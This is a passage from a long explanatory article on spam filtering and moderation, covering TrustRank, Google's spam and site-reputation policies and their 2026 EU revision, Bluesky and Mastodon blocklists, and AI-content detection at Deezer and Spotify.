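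Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They looked for seeds by running PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites whose links lead to much of the web. Many of the top candidates were spam, because spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites. The researchers therefore took the top 25,000 and kept the roughly 7,900 that a major web directory listed. They examined the first 1,250 of these by hand and chose 178, each run by a clearly identifiable institution such as a government body, a university or a company.

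To test TrustRank, the researchers ranked all the sites by PageRank and cut the ranking into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The top group had 86 sites and the second 665. Gyöngyi classified 50 sites from each group by hand. Of these, 748 were usable, with 613 good and 135 spam. Almost 20% of the usable sites in PageRank's second group were spam, as were about half of those in the ninth and tenth. When the researchers re-ranked the web by TrustRank and cut it into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

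TrustRank was much less useful for sites further down the ranking. If a search engine had accepted only the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the sampled sites it accepted would have been good, against 82% if it had accepted the whole sample. It would also have excluded 45% of the good sites. Another limit was that 13.2 million sites, or 43% of the total, had no incoming links and so got no trust. The researchers thought this did little harm because such sites rank low anyway. That is reasonable from the searcher's side, but it means a good new site can't gain trust until someone links to it.

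Gyöngyi judged both the seeds and the test sites, though he first watched search company staff at work to learn their methods. He set aside 43 sites he couldn't assess, mainly East Asian ones without an English translation. A real search engine that used seeds would have the same problem on a larger scale, since its checkers can vouch only for sites they understand.

### Google's rules against pages made to rank

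Google now sets rules about which links count. Its spam policies forbid buying links to improve a ranking, excessive exchanges of links, and forum comments stuffed with links. Advertisers may pay for a link if it carries a tag that stops it from counting as a vote. Automated systems find most violations, and human reviewers can impose a penalty, called a manual action, that may lower pages in the results or remove them.

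In March 2024, Google banned "scaled content abuse", the reuse of expired domains to boost rankings, and "site reputation abuse", in which a trusted site hosts an outsider's pages. The first ban replaced an older rule against mass-produced pages, which had focused on cases where automation was obvious. Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) explained that it was no longer always clear whether a machine had made a page.

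Examples of scaled content abuse in Google's current policy include using generative AI to make many pages that add nothing for users, stitching together other sites' pages, and spreading the output over several sites to hide how much there is. Google's guidance on generative AI describes the tools as useful for researching a topic and structuring original work, so a site can publish AI-written text and stay within the rules. The rule is hard to apply because it depends on an author's purpose, which Google has to infer from signs such as volume and repetition. A person who translates thousands of public records because nobody else has done so may look much like a spammer.

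Google expected the 2024 changes, together with its work since 2022, to cut "low-quality, unoriginal content" in search results by 40%. After the rollout finished on 19 April 2024, it reported a cut of 45%. In the announcement, Google didn't give the starting amount or explain how it judged quality, so outsiders can't check the figure. The figure also dates from the spring of 2024, and AI text on the web has grown a great deal since.

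Visokay and colleagues found that AI text is rarer on heavily linked websites, which suggests that a search engine relying on links alone would show less of it than a random sample of the web. Google uses many other signals, so the finding doesn't measure how much AI text appears in Google's results.

Google also adjusts its automated detection through "spam updates", which the consultancy GSQi (2026) compares to patches for spam that the main ranking system lets through. Google's status dashboard lists one in 2025, which took almost 27 days to roll out, and three in 2026 up to the end of August, which took between 19.5 hours and less than three days. According to Search Engine Journal (2026), Google announced no new types of spam with the August 2026 update, but GSQi saw very large drops among the sites the update affected. These are the consultancy's own cases, many of them companies that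 had sought its help, so they are weak evidence of how many sites fell or how many deserved to.

In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam rules also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers it shows with search results. A spammer whose page never ranks highly may still profit if an AI answer repeats the page's claims.

### Publishers who lost their traffic

Some sites lose their search ranking without breaking any rule. In 2022 and 2023, Google released several "helpful content" updates meant to demote pages written for search engines instead of people. The trade news site PPC Land reports that independent publishers who had lost traffic later met Google staff. Attendees said Google acknowledged that its algorithm had unintentionally destroyed good sites, but offered no compensation or quick recovery.

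PPC Land openly sides with the small publishers and doesn't give an error rate. Even so, the acknowledged error was a false positive, and the affected sites could do little about it. Google notifies a site's owner of a manual action and lets the owner request reconsideration, but a site that drops because the ranking formula changed has no penalty to appeal.

Recent changes also seem to favour well-known sites. In *Google March Core Update Visibility Shifts & Patterns In the US* (2026), the search consultant Aleyda Solis compared how prominently American websites appeared before and after a general ranking update in March 2026. Prominence shifted from many directories, aggregators and quick-answer sites to established brands, institutions, specialist sites and dominant platforms. That may be better for searchers, since many directories add little to the sites they list. But a new publisher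 with good pages would find it harder to be noticed, as it would under TrustRank with institutional seeds.

### Renting out a good reputation

Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. This lets a respected newspaper's new article rank well at once, but it also lets a payday lender rank better by paying to put its page on the newspaper's site. Search specialists call this "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation). It resembles an attack edge in a web of trust, except that the honest member is paid to vouch for the attacker's page.

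Google's March 2024 rule covered only very low-value outside content that the host did not closely oversee. That November, Google widened the rule. According to Search Engine Land, even content made with the host's involvement could now break it if the main goal was to exploit the site's ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reports that news sites in Germany that had ranked high for discount codes then vanished from the top results.

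According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), a publisher who hid the penalized pages from search still had to write to Google to explain this before the penalty could be lifted. Moving the pages elsewhere on the same domain could look like evasion and lead to broader action against the site.

Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews that earn a commission are ordinary sources of income. A manual action could remove such a section from search almost overnight, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the conduct of the largest technology companies. The Commission was concerned that the rule affected a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money (JURIST,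 *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*, 2025). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said news publishers might be losing important revenue at a difficult time for the industry, RTÉ reported.

Google called the investigation misguided. In *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam*, it argued that users who find a payday loan page on a trusted site think they are dealing with that site rather than a scammer. It also argued that if sites could buy rankings this way, they would displace sites that invest in their own work. Google added that many smaller creators supported the rule, and that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

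This defence is convincing for a payday loan page that the host never looked at. It is weaker for a coupon section that a newspaper helps to edit and its readers use, although that section may also rank largely because of the newspaper's name. Google's case against the publishers was weakest where they were involved in the content, and by widening the rule in 2024 Google had made that involvement matter less.

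### The change of August 2026

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reported in May that Google had offered the Commission changes to avoid a fine. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced on 28 August that, from 30 August, manual actions under the rule would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). They still apply elsewhere.

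In Europe, Google may instead classify the pages as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time they rank on their own merits. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that a demotion pushes a page below the place it would otherwise have, while separation removes the advantage it gets from its host site. A casino page on a university's site may rank about the same under either treatment. The same page can now appear in search results in Germany but not in the United States.

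The revised policy also includes guidance that applies worldwide. Reviewers consider whether the pages match the host's design and quality, who takes responsibility for them, and whether near-identical copies appear on other sites. No single factor is decisive. A coupon section that a publisher helps to select, labels as commercial and links from its home page is unlikely to draw a penalty. An unsigned article promoting cannabis oil on a business magazine's site would probably draw one outside Europe if it was copied from a marketplace and no other page on the site linked to it. The host's involvement therefore counts in its favour again, including for American publishers.

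European site owners get quicker answers to reconsideration requests, with more detailed reasons, and can take a dispute to an outside mediator if their site is eligible. Few of the other people harmed by filters in these cases have had anything comparable. Neither Carlos Fenollosa, whose emails went missing, nor the publishers hit by the helpful content updates could ask an outsider to review the decision.

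*Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcoming the "repeal" of the policy. "Repeal" overstates the change, since Google can still separate the pages in Europe. Regnier added that the Commission would monitor how Google applies the new approach. Companies that breach the Act risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover.

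In a separate case, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search favours some services of its parent company, Alphabet, in its rankings, including shopping comparison and flights. The decision is relevant to capture, though it doesn't concern spam, because Google decides how high other companies' pages rank while competing with some of them for the same searchers.

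### Letting readers choose the seeds

European publishers now have more say in how Google ranks them, but searchers have no new choice of whose judgements to trust. Page, Brin and colleagues began their 1998 paper by observing that a page's importance is inherently subjective and depends on the reader's interests, knowledge and attitudes. They then set out to measure the objective aspects of importance, which led to a single score for each page that was the same for all readers.

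TrustRank's formula would also work with a different set of seeds for each reader. In the three-page web without the spammer's comment link, the blog would score 0.289 for a reader who trusts the blog, compared with 0.163 for one who trusts the museum. A link farm would still score zero for both readers. A spammer who tricked a site that only one of them trusted would gain much less with the other, so no single seed list would be worth the effort of manipulating.

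One reason for a search engine to prefer a common list is that it would have to recompute scores for the whole web for each set of seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues mention earlier work on versions of PageRank for particular topics, which need only one calculation per topic. Readers would also have to pick their own seeds, and experience with the PGP web of trust suggests that most wouldn't bother unless someone offered them a ready-made list.

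## Shared blocklists on Bluesky and Mastodon

On Bluesky, any user can publish a blocklist that others can apply with a click. Mastodon is free software that runs thousands of separate but connected social networks, called servers. It also has shared blocklists, but a server's administrator applies them for everyone with an account there.

### How Bluesky divides moderation

The company that runs Bluesky takes down accounts and posts that break its rules and labels others, for example as "rude" or "spam". Users can set the app to hide posts with a given label, show a warning first, or ignore the label.

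Bluesky's own labeler is built into its app, but anyone can run one, and users can add as many as they like. In its account of the design, Bluesky says it kept labels separate from the servers that store people's posts because users can move their accounts between servers, so a removal by one server might not last. People who reject the company's labels can switch to a different app that reads the same network.

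Blocklists arrived in September 2023. A subscriber can mute or block every account on a list, and the app does the same to accounts the list's author adds later. A blocklist hides everything an account posts, whereas labels mostly apply to single posts.

| | Who decides | Whom it affects | Where to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky takedown | The company | Everyone | The company, where a person reviews each appeal |
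| Bluesky label | The company, or anyone who runs a labeler | All users of the app for the company's labels, subscribers for the rest | The labeler, which need not accept complaints |
| Bluesky blocklist | Any user | Subscribers and the accounts on the list | The list's author |
| Mastodon server block | The server's administrator | Everyone on both servers | The administrator |

Bluesky (2026) reports on the company's share of moderation in 2025, when the network grew from 25.9 million to 41.4 million users. The company applied 16.49 million labels, 95% of them automatically, and made 2.45 million takedowns. Users sent it 9.97 million reports, and 267,509 users appealed at least one decision. Bluesky treats the low number of appeals as a sign that most of its decisions stand unchallenged, but people appeal only if they notice a label and think an appeal is worth the effort.

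Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in an outside audit, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. They judged 1,000 labelled posts by hand, split almost equally among nine labels, and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. Agreement ranged from 100% for "porn" to 51% for "rude", though they saw replies without the surrounding conversation. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky uses it raises overall agreement to about 95%, because "porn" is far more common than "rude".

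Bluesky's labeler misses much more than it wrongly flags. In another 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Singh and colleagues found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled only six. With so few cases, the true share of harmful posts that Bluesky labels could be anywhere from about 11% to 41%.

Mistakes also take time to correct. In the data Singh and colleagues studied, Bluesky withdrew 206,724 labels from posts. It typically removed "rude" or "intolerant" labels about two weeks after the post went up, and spam labels more than six weeks after, when few people would still have been reading the post.

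### Who writes the blocklists

Bluesky's records of blocks and lists are public, so researchers can study them in ways they can't on most platforms. Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026), in *Open or Blocked Skies?*, downloaded the records of all 34.3 million users on 14 April 2025. They found 39,589 blocklists. A quarter were empty and 56% had no subscribers. The table compares the lists that had subscribers with blocks that users made one at a time.

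| | Individual blocks | Blocklists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who block others this way | 12.6% | 2.52% |
| Share of users whom others block this way | 27.6% | 8.78% |
| Share of all posts affected | 90.2% | 66.5% |
| Blocking relationships created | 119 million | 16.1 billion |

The last row is so lopsided because one subscription to a list of 10,000 accounts creates 10,000 blocks at once.

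The 66.5% figure counts every post that at least one list subscriber can't see. More than 97% of users subscribe to no list, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Bluesky is hidden from a typical user. The share is high because lists include the most active accounts. Accounts on lists had written 348 posts on average, compared with about five for accounts that nobody had blocked.

Roughly 14,000 people, or 0.043% of users, created the active lists. The 100 most popular lists covered 66.3% of subscribers and had only 79 authors. The most popular list had 379,036 subscribers, and its author could block an account for all of them by adding one name. One person's mistake or grudge could therefore affect hundreds of thousands of users, but these figures don't measure how often authors make mistakes.

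Power is still less concentrated than in email, where Spamhaus dominates. When Sokoto and colleagues compared every pair of active Bluesky lists, the median overlap was zero, and 99.6% of pairs had almost no members in common. A wrong entry on one list therefore rarely appears on another. But mail administrators can avoid wrongful blocks by refusing only senders that appear on two lists, and a Bluesky user who did the same would block almost nobody.

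The 15 lists with the most subscribers covered very different things. Six were political, with titles such as "MAGA", and together had 721,792 subscribers. Four aimed at AI-generated content, cryptocurrency and Nazi symbols had 230,107, and three aimed at spammers and people who collect others' posts in bulk had 215,746.

### How many entries are mistakes?

Sokoto and colleagues found that 31.7% of the accounts on blocklists had never posted, and that some of these silent accounts were on lists meant to stop spam. Some users also complained that they had been listed by mistake, and the researchers took both as signs of errors.

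A silent account may belong to someone who only reads and whom a list's author added along with many others. It may also be a dormant bot, or a spammer that has never needed to post. Bluesky's transparency report describes spammers who follow huge numbers of people to get noticed, which doesn't require posting. Some owners may have deleted their posts before April 2025. The share of silent accounts listed by mistake could therefore be high or low, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the other 68.3%, if any, were also listed by mistake.

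Takedowns provide a rough check on the lists. Of the 950,404 accounts that the company had removed, 37.8% were on at least one list with subscribers. About 12% of all accounts on such lists had been removed, compared with 3% of accounts overall, so the lists do pick out rule-breakers at about four times the average rate. Most listed accounts have broken no rule that the company enforces with removal, which is unsurprising because so many subscribers are trying to avoid politics they dislike.

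Sokoto and colleagues also scored posts for toxicity with an automatic classifier. Each user's most toxic post scored 0.66 on average for accounts on lists, against 0.29 for accounts that nobody had blocked. Much of this gap may come from volume, since the most toxic of 348 posts will usually score higher than the most toxic of five. Among accounts of similar visibility, those on lists were still more toxic on average, but only by about 0.16 standard deviations.

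Measuring error directly would require checking a random sample of each list's entries against the list's description. Sokoto and colleagues didn't attempt this, and for many lists it would be impossible because the list's creator never wrote a usable description.

Appearing on a blocklist didn't make people post less. In the four weeks around the time an account reached a given number of blocks, its posts, followers and likes rose compared with those of similar accounts that had few or no blocks. Sokoto and colleagues suggest that some people respond to being blocked by posting more, and that their supporters rally around them. But Bluesky doesn't tell users when someone blocks them, so many can't have known. People also tend to get blocked when one of their posts spreads widely, which would also bring them followers. The researchers adjusted for earlier popularity and activity, but this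 can't fully account for a sudden burst of attention.

Blocks of both kinds hid only 0.82% of existing follow relationships, since people who block an account rarely follow it. That is reassuring for established accounts, but the figure doesn't include readers an account might have gained, who are the main loss for a newcomer added to a popular list by mistake.

### Lists and labels against AI-generated content

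None of the 13 labels Singh and colleagues examined marks a post as AI-generated, so Bluesky users who want to avoid AI content have had to rely on one another.

Some users subscribe to the AI Imagery Labeler, a volunteer service. Its handbook defines an AI-generated image as any visual content that AI has created or modified, and compares its label to one for nudity, which implies no criticism. The anonymous moderators learn to recognise the usual signs of AI images by eye, without detection software. A program also labels posts that carry hashtags for AI art, which is accurate but catches only people who disclose their use of AI with a hashtag.

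A blocklist goes further because it blocks the whole account, not only its pictures. The volunteer account @moderation-lists.bsky.social maintains several, including one for people who post AI art or promote cryptocurrency and NFTs (tokens that record ownership of digital items). Volunteers find accounts through a keyword search and check each one before adding it. They look for many versions of one subject posted in quick succession, mangled hands or lettering, and constant promotion. They say that AI images have become harder to recognise, and that they act on an image's appearance only when they are sure.

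The volunteers also expect to make mistakes. AI researchers and people who have posted a single AI image are supposed to stay off the list. The volunteers consider researchers the most likely to be added by mistake, because their posts contain the same keywords. For people who have posted a single AI image, they recommend the labeler as a milder measure.

Other people are listed deliberately, under a rule. If someone publishes data scraped for training AI, the volunteers add that person and everyone who likes or follows them, much as some email operators list a spammer's neighbours. A follower who has never made an AI image belongs there by the list's own standard, but is a false positive for subscribers who did not know about the rule or did not want it.

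The researchers' fears came true in November 2024, after a developer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a collection of one million public Bluesky posts. He received insults and death threats, took the collection down within 12 hours and apologised. Yan, who also works in AI, reports in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* that many of the company's researchers and developers were then added to anti-AI blocklists, as was Yan. Some researchers said the episode had put them off using Bluesky.

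Yan responded with his own list of accounts that had been both anti-AI and abusive. One of those accounts shared the list with about 20,000 followers, and Yan began to get hostile replies, even to a Thanksgiving message, and requests from people who wanted to be added. Anyone can see who is on a Bluesky list, and *lessons from a making a moderation list* notes that people have built alerts that notify them as soon as someone adds them to one.

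Subscriptions to blocklists are also public, unlike subscriptions to labelers, and this has allowed further retaliation. *Bidirectional List-Based Labelers, but for Small Communities* (Joshua, 2026) describes the Anti "Anti-AI" Labeler, a service that tracks people who subscribe to certain lists so that AI enthusiasts can avoid them.

People can ask the volunteers at @moderation-lists.bsky.social to remove an entry by filling in a form, but the volunteers reserve the right to refuse. They also warn about "Trojan accounts", which someone deliberately gets onto a list and then renames after a well-known user, so that the list appears to block a respected person. This damages trust in the list, although it still blocks the same accounts.

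If an author refuses to fix a list, Bluesky seldom steps in. It received 119,344 reports about lists in 2025, some about lists used for harassment. Since April 2025 it has automatically hidden reported lists with abusive titles or descriptions until their authors rewrite them. The check covers only the title and description, so a list with inoffensive wording passes even if it includes the wrong people.

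Deleting a list may not undo all its blocks. The blogger Muffett quotes someone who complained that parts of the blocks remained after Bluesky deleted some abusive lists, and who reported getting about 20 questions a day about the problem.

Shared blocklists also make it hard to judge an account's unpopularity from its block count. In March 2026 Bluesky's developers announced Attie, an AI tool for building custom feeds. ForkLog's *Bluesky's AI Service Ranks High in Platform Blocks* reported that within days Attie's account had about 141,000 blocks and 1,500 followers. Only US Vice President JD Vance had more blocks, with over 180,000. Few people had tried the tool, which was open only to conference attendees and a waiting list. Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) argues that most of the blocks came from subscribers to lists such as "AI Slop Blocklist", whose maintainers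 had added Attie on their behalf.

The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the numbers well. A year earlier, one list alone had 379,036 subscribers, and several of the most popular lists targeted Trump supporters. If the count included subscribers, Vance's total would probably have been much higher than 180,000. Many people may simply have blocked Attie themselves when they heard about it. Galbiati, Bono and colleagues (2026) examined more than three million Bluesky blocks in *Who's Blocking Whom?* and found that only about 5% followed a recent direct interaction between the two accounts. Either way, the 141,000 blocks measure hostility to AI tools in general rather than experience with Attie.

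### When one server cuts off another

On Mastodon, the server that stores a user's posts also moderates what she sees. Its administrator can discipline users on that server but not those on other servers. If another server tolerates harassment or spam, the administrator can block it entirely, which also hides its users who did nothing wrong. Members who disagree can only try to persuade the administrator or move to another server, and moving is harder than on Bluesky.

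Even administrators don't always realise how drastic it is to suspend a server. During a wave of cryptocurrency spam in May 2023, sign-ups at mastodon.social, one of the largest servers, jumped from three a minute to 900, according to Krebs (2023). Sunny Garden's *Spam Comes To The Fediverse* (2023), written for the users of a smaller server, reports that at least two other servers suspended mastodon.social without realising that this would delete every follow between their users and its users. (The "fediverse" is the wider network that Mastodon servers belong to.) For direct-message spam, the article recommends a milder setting, called a limit, because an administrator can lift it later without losing any connections.

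Outsiders often can't find out which servers an administrator has blocked, or why. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, checked 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published their blocklists, and only 169 of those gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, at 70%, followed by harassment and bots. AI-generated content wasn't among the ten most common, probably because blocking a whole server is a poor way to stop content that its users post in small amounts.

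Many administrators start from a shared list instead of building their own. Some of these lists require agreement among servers. Seirdy Tier-0, for example, includes a server only if at least 15 of 27 chosen blocklists contain it, which protects against one administrator's bad judgement. But the 27 sources are secret, and their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. Tools such as FediBlockHole copy blocks automatically from other servers' lists, so several of the 15 could be repeating one decision.

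Lists based on agreement also favour the concerns of whoever is asked. Another list, CARIAD, drew on the blocks of the largest Mastodon servers. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 people, most of them moderators. One participant objected that white men run most of those servers and that the list would not protect Black, Asian or transgender users. Another worried about wrongful bans, because hostile users sometimes organise mass reports against members of minorities. A list that needs wide agreement will be slow to include a server that harasses only a small group, but one that needs little agreement is easier to turn against that group.

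The people interviewed disagreed about which error was worse. One thought a mistaken block caused at most a temporary loss of contact, because users would complain and the administrator could reverse it. That is a fair argument if users would notice the gap, but it is weaker when neither side knows the other exists. Another interviewee refused to apply "someone else's moral judgment" to a whole community. Several used shared lists anyway, because checking every server by hand took too long. *Fediverse Blocklists*, a study of how developers build such lists, identifies three general problems: a list doesn't include the criteria used to make it, an entry is either on it or off it, and the list can keep growing.

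### Spam from unattended servers

Attackers flooded the fediverse with spam for almost a week, starting on 16 February 2024. According to Sunny Garden (2024), their scripts opened randomly named accounts on servers that let anyone register, many of them small and with no administrator watching. The attackers appeared to be young people in Japan who were quarrelling with another group on the chat service Discord. Fyra Labs' *Cyberbullying Gone Global* linked the first wave to one group but couldn't prove who was behind all the later ones.

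Earlier attackers had used big servers such as mastodon.social, which had staff to respond. According to TechCrunch, Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, said the new attack was harder to moderate because small servers often have fewer tools. Server blocklists were also badly suited to the attack. The servers were neglected rather than malicious, so each block also cut off honest users, and the attackers could move to another unmonitored server. The security specialist Kevin Beaumont, quoted by Tedium (2024), pointed out that the network had no spam filtering.

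Rochko advised administrators to approve new accounts by hand and to block disposable email addresses, according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*. Mastodon's next update closed registration by default on newly installed servers and added a feature to close it on servers that appear to have no one in charge. These changes made attacks harder but left newcomers with fewer servers they could join without approval.

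The network coped better with a second attack in October 2024. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, kept a "Do Not Interact" list of the worst servers, and its FediCheck service applied the list automatically for administrators who had signed up. Volunteers and administrators dealt with many of the affected servers, and IFTAS then added the rest to its list. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) reports that the community stopped almost all of the spam within 48 hours. IFTAS partly credited the new registration feature, so it isn't clear how much the shared list helped.

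The list depended on IFTAS, which was running out of money. Its *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* reports that nine months of appeals to foundations, companies and other organisations brought in just under $10,000 for 2024, mostly from a crowdfunding campaign. IFTAS's budget for 2025 and 2026 was $1.2 million, which included the cost of a service to scan servers' uploads for images of child sexual abuse.

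In March 2025, five months after the October attack, IFTAS closed most of its services, including the scanning service and its Bluesky labeler (IFTAS, 2025). It stopped hosting FediCheck and offered the software for download, so administrators who wanted automatic updates had to run it themselves. It shut its online community for moderators on 30 October 2025.

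## AI detection on music and social media platforms

IFTAS ran out of money trying to filter content for thousands of small servers. Commercial platforms have far larger budgets, and since 2025 several have used AI detectors to decide which songs, posts and videos to promote.

### The flood at Deezer

Generators such as Suno and Udio turn a short written request into a finished song. The French streaming service Deezer has run its own detector on uploads since the beginning of 2025 and publishes some of the results. Deezer (2026) reported in October that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that such tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days.

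The table gives earlier figures from WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property), Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and an April release by Deezer (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
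| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

So far, AI music has added to human music without replacing it, although the last column also includes any AI tracks that the detector missed.

AI-generated songs get between 1% and 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Uploaders commit this fraud by having automated accounts play their own tracks to collect royalties. WIPO explains that royalties come from a limited pool, so each fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else.

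Deezer's figures also suggest that most fake plays go to tracks its detector doesn't class as fully AI-generated. If AI songs get 1% to 3% of plays and 85% of those are fake, they account for between a tenth and a third of all fake plays.

### Classifiers, watermarks and signed records

Deezer uses a statistical classifier that, like Gmail's filter, learns from examples, in this case human-made and machine-made songs. The platform chooses the score above which it acts. According to Deezer, the tool recognises songs from the most widely used generators, can be trained on examples from others, and is getting better at detecting songs from generators it wasn't trained on. Most listeners can't recognise AI songs by ear. In a 2025 test that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from a real one, a worse result than guessing should have produced.

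A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its own output. According to *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Meta's Content Seal invisibly marks pictures from the company's Muse Image generator and is meant to survive cropping, resizing and screenshots. Text has fewer places to hide a signal. One common method uses a secret rule to split the vocabulary in two and makes the generator favour words from one half.

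Suppose a watermark makes a chatbot pick certain favoured words 75% of the time, while a person picks them 50% of the time. In a 200-word passage, the chatbot would use about 150 favoured words and the person about 100. A person would almost never reach 150 by chance. If someone rewrites half of the chatbot's words, the passage would have about 125 favoured words, and about one human passage in 4,000 would have at least that many. If they rewrite four-fifths, it would have about 110, and 9% of human passages would have at least that many. Watermarks also identify only the output of companies that add them.

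Signed provenance data resembles DKIM in email. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or program attaches a record of how it made or edited a file, then signs the record so that any alteration can be detected. The Next Web reports that OpenAI uses both C2PA records and Google's SynthID watermark for its images. A valid record from an AI tool is good evidence that the tool made the picture, but a missing record isn't evidence either way, because screenshots don't carry the record and most genuine photographs never had one.

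### How often detectors are wrong

Early text detectors often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for AI output. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English exam for foreign speakers. On average, the detectors classified 61% of these essays as AI-written, yet they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. Many of the detectors measured how predictable a text was to a language model, and both chatbot prose and the prose of people with a limited English vocabulary are predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the exam essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

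The best detectors have improved a great deal since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one on passages of many kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and the best of them, Pangram, produced almost no false positives or false negatives, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that "humanizers" had rewritten to avoid detection. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without becoming less accurate. 404 Media still cautions that Pangram makes both kinds of error.

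A detector with a low average error rate can still have a higher rate for one group, so a global platform would need to test it on each language and on less fluent writers. Work that mixes human and AI writing is even harder to classify. If a woman drafts a post and a chatbot polishes every sentence, people will disagree about whether the post counts as AI-generated, and a detector can't resolve that disagreement.

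Music detectors may be fragile. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and Its Challenges*, Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) reported that they had easily trained a classifier to 99.8% accuracy, but warned that a good test score isn't enough because altered audio and unfamiliar generators cause problems for such a classifier. Deezer's October 2026 release gives no error rate for the system it now runs.

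People who evade detection mostly exploit weaknesses in the detectors. A writer can paraphrase text and an uploader can process audio, testing each version on a public detector. Deezer now licenses its detector to other companies, which helps honest distributors check what they receive but also gives evaders more possible ways to test their changes.

Error rates also affect the statistics that platforms publish. Deezer (2026) reported in November that almost 57% of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In its survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures describe different groups, and the first is very sensitive to false positives. If newcomers each brought 500 human-made songs, a false positive rate of 0.01% per track would lead Deezer to wrongly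 find an AI track in about 5% of their collections, and a rate of 0.1% would raise that to about 39%.

### What a mistake costs a musician

The cost of a false positive depends on what the platform does with a flag.

| Measure | Example | What a wrongly flagged musician loses |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Deezer tags albums as AI-generated | Credibility with listeners who see the tag |
| Demotion | Spotify stops recommending tracks it considers spam | New listeners, though fans can still find the songs |
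| Loss of royalties | Deezer pays nothing for plays it judges fraudulent | Income from those plays |
| Removal or refusal | A distributor won't release a song | Every listener on the services it supplies |

Deezer tags the tracks its detector flags as AI-generated and also excludes them from automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. It had excluded 42 million tracks by August 2026. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let users hide AI-generated music from their search results, which would make a wrong tag more damaging. If about 95,000 human-made tracks are uploaded each day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 95 of them are wrongly tagged.

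Deezer has been more cautious about removal. It said in October that deleting AI music or cutting off its royalties would need careful consideration. But Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reported in July that Deezer would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months. A rule against unplayed tracks could also remove music by undiscovered beginners.

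### Spotify's 75 million tracks

Spotify has repeatedly said that it removed more than 75 million spam tracks, but it is unclear whether it did so once or in each of two years. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reported the figure in September 2025, when it referred to the previous year. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that Spotify gave the same number in July 2026 for the preceding 12 months. Spotify repeated it in October without naming a period, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026).

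The spam that Spotify described in 2025 was not limited to AI songs. It included mass uploads, duplicates with altered details, and tracks just over 30 seconds long, because a play earns royalties once it reaches 30 seconds. Spammers can do all of this without AI, although Spotify's announcement, which MyJoyOnline carried, says that AI tools have made it easier. The financial incentive has also grown, as Spotify's yearly payments for music rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024.

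Spotify also said in October that it had kept more than 50 million tracks out of its recommendations in 2026. *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) describes them as AI slop and spam. Listeners may still be able to find many of them by searching.

Spotify's filter flags uploaders as well as tracks, much as Gmail scores senders as well as messages. Flagging uploaders makes detection depend less on how good AI music sounds, since someone who uploads thousands of songs in a week stands out even if each song is convincing. The false positives are likely to be legitimate uploaders who behave like spammers, such as a record label putting a large back catalogue online.

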